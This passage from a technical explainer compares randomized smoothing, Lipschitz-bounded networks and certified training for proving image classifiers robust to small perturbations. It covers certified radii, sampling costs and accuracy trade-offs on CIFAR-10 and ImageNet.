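The proof for two labels uses the worst case, the base classifier that would lose votes fastest as the image moves. Its border is flat and at right angles to the movement. If 84.1% of the noisy copies fall on the "cat" side, the border is one standard deviation (σ) away. Any movement shorter than σ then leaves more than half of the copies on that side. Nobody can certify a larger radius from the vote alone, because the base classifier might have this flat border.

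The program has to estimate the probabilities from noisy copies of the image. Suppose σ is 0.5 and 84,500 of 100,000 copies get the label "cat". With 99.9% confidence, the true probability of "cat" is at least 84.1%. The runner-up then has at most 15.9%, so R = 0.25 × (1 − (−1)) = 0.5. The program picks the candidate label from a separate set of 100 copies, because choosing and testing it on the same copies would bias the estimate.

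Even a unanimous vote gives only a limited radius. If all n copies agree, p_A is at least 0.001^(1/n) with 99.9% confidence. The radius is then 1.5σ for 100 copies and 3.8σ for 100,000.

With smoothing, random samples can rule out deliberate attacks, which sampling a box could not do. The noise blurs the border between labels, so the vote can change only gradually as the image changes. For example, the label of the linear classifier described earlier changes when a weighted sum of 3,072 changes exceeds 320. With noise of one unit per value, 100,000 noisy copies would almost certainly all get the right label, which would certify a radius of 3.8 units. That certificate is correct, because the shortest attack is 320/√3,072, or 5.8, units long. But it covers only a ball of radius 3.8 around the image, and the corners of the box are 55 units away.

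Brau and colleagues point out that smoothing is itself a Lipschitz method. For any base classifier, Φ⁻¹ of a label's probability changes by at most 1/σ per unit of distance.

The guarantee is probabilistic. With the usual settings, each certificate has up to a 0.1% chance of being wrong, so 10,000 certificates might include about ten false ones. The guarantee also applies only to the smoothed classifier. The base classifier can still change its label after a tiny change to the image, so the deployed system has to take the vote as well. With 100 copies, a vote on a full-size photograph took 0.15 seconds, and the program declined to label 12% of images because the vote was too close. An attacker can provoke such refusals by pushing an image towards a tie.

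Certifying one photograph took 110 seconds with 100,000 noisy copies. *RRISE* (2026) gives a total of more than 1,500 GPU-hours for ImageNet's 50,000 validation images, and explores whether a program could learn to predict certificates for new images with fewer runs of the network. *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) uses a linear approximation of the network to calculate the effect of the noise, which made certification almost ten times as fast.

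The base classifier has to recognise noisy images, which ordinary networks do badly. The same paper lists earlier results for CIFAR-10, including a method with Laplace noise that certified 12.8% of images with an ordinary base classifier and 60.4% with one trained on noisy images, both at a radius of 0.5 (measured by the sum of the absolute changes). An engineer can avoid retraining by putting a denoiser in front of the classifier. *Adaptive Diffusion Denoised Smoothing* (2025) does this with a diffusion model, a generative network that turns noise into images, and a ready-made BEiT classifier with 88.6% accuracy on ImageNet.

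Using a diffusion denoiser with a pretrained classifier can give lower certified accuracy than training a classifier to handle noise. On MNIST, with σ = 0.25 and a radius of 0.5, *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift* (2025) lists certified accuracies of 92.0% for the denoiser with a pretrained classifier and 98.0% for a classifier trained to vote consistently under noise. Their clean accuracies were 94.2% and 99.4%, respectively.

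On ImageNet, smoothing was already certifying more images than Lipschitz-bounded networks at larger radii years ago. In 2019, Cohen and colleagues certified 37% of a sample of 500 photographs at radius 1, with a clean accuracy of 57%. *Certified Robustness from Approximate Gaussian Mixture Structures in Pretrained Latent Spaces* (2026) reports 45.0% for a 2020 method that combines smoothing with adversarial training, and higher figures for methods that use diffusion models. LipNeXt certifies 22.4%, about half the 2020 figure, but its certificate is free of sampling error and takes one run of the network instead of 100,000.

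### Using these methods on a faulty classifier

Suppose an engineer has a classifier that gives wrong labels in a known region.

| Question | Certified training | Lipschitz-bounded network | Randomized smoothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can it use the existing classifier? | As a starting point or a teacher | As a teacher at most | Yes, with noise training or a denoiser |
| Can it target a chosen region? | Yes, but it may fail | Only through the training data | Only through the training data |
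| What does a new image require? | A verifier, often with a limit of 1,000 seconds | One run of the network | About 100,000 runs |

Certified training comes closest to repair. An engineer can add the faulty box, with its correct label, to the training data and then run a verifier. If the verifier proves the property, the result is a region-wise repair. But training minimizes the average loss over the box and tens of thousands of photographs, so it may improve the average and still leave the box unproved. The best CIFAR-10 network at 2/255 still has no certificate for 34% of test images. Giving the box more weight in the loss would help, but the network would do worse on the photographs.

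Retraining also makes the network misclassify many images it used to get right. At 2/255, AD-CERT's teacher classifies 88.67% of the CIFAR-10 test images correctly and the student 79.21%, so at least 946 of the 10,000 images go from right to wrong. At 8/255, at least 1,986 do. In return, the student has proofs that the teacher lacks. Melis and colleagues tried to verify each teacher on ten images, with 1,000 seconds per image, and verified none. Many of the solver-based repairs lost less than two percentage points of accuracy, but most of them gave guarantees only for a list of images.

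The other two approaches vary widely in how much accuracy they lose. LipNeXt classifies 92.7% of CIFAR-10 images correctly when trained with generated images, but its 57.0% on ImageNet is more than 30 points below the BEiT classifier. For smoothing, more noise certifies larger radii but obscures more of the image. Raising σ from 0.25 to 1 in the 2019 experiments lowered clean accuracy on ImageNet from 67% to 44%.

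A certificate for a new image shows that the predicted label is stable, but the label may still be wrong. If a Lipschitz-bounded or smoothed classifier confidently mistakes a pedestrian for a lamp post, the certificate proves that it makes the same mistake on every nearby image. Repair would remove that mistake, because the engineer supplies the correct label. Certified accuracy counts only correctly classified test images, so it does not measure how often such stable mistakes occur.

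In exchange, these certificates work on new images. A Lipschitz-bounded network satisfies a form of global robustness by design, since its scores can change only slowly at every input. The program can also certify an image after an attacker has altered it. If the altered image has a certified radius of 0.2 and the attacker changed it by less than 0.2, the original must get the same label. PatchPro's patches lacked this protection. LipNeXt needs only one run for this check, so a vehicle could check every camera frame and slow down when the radius is too small.
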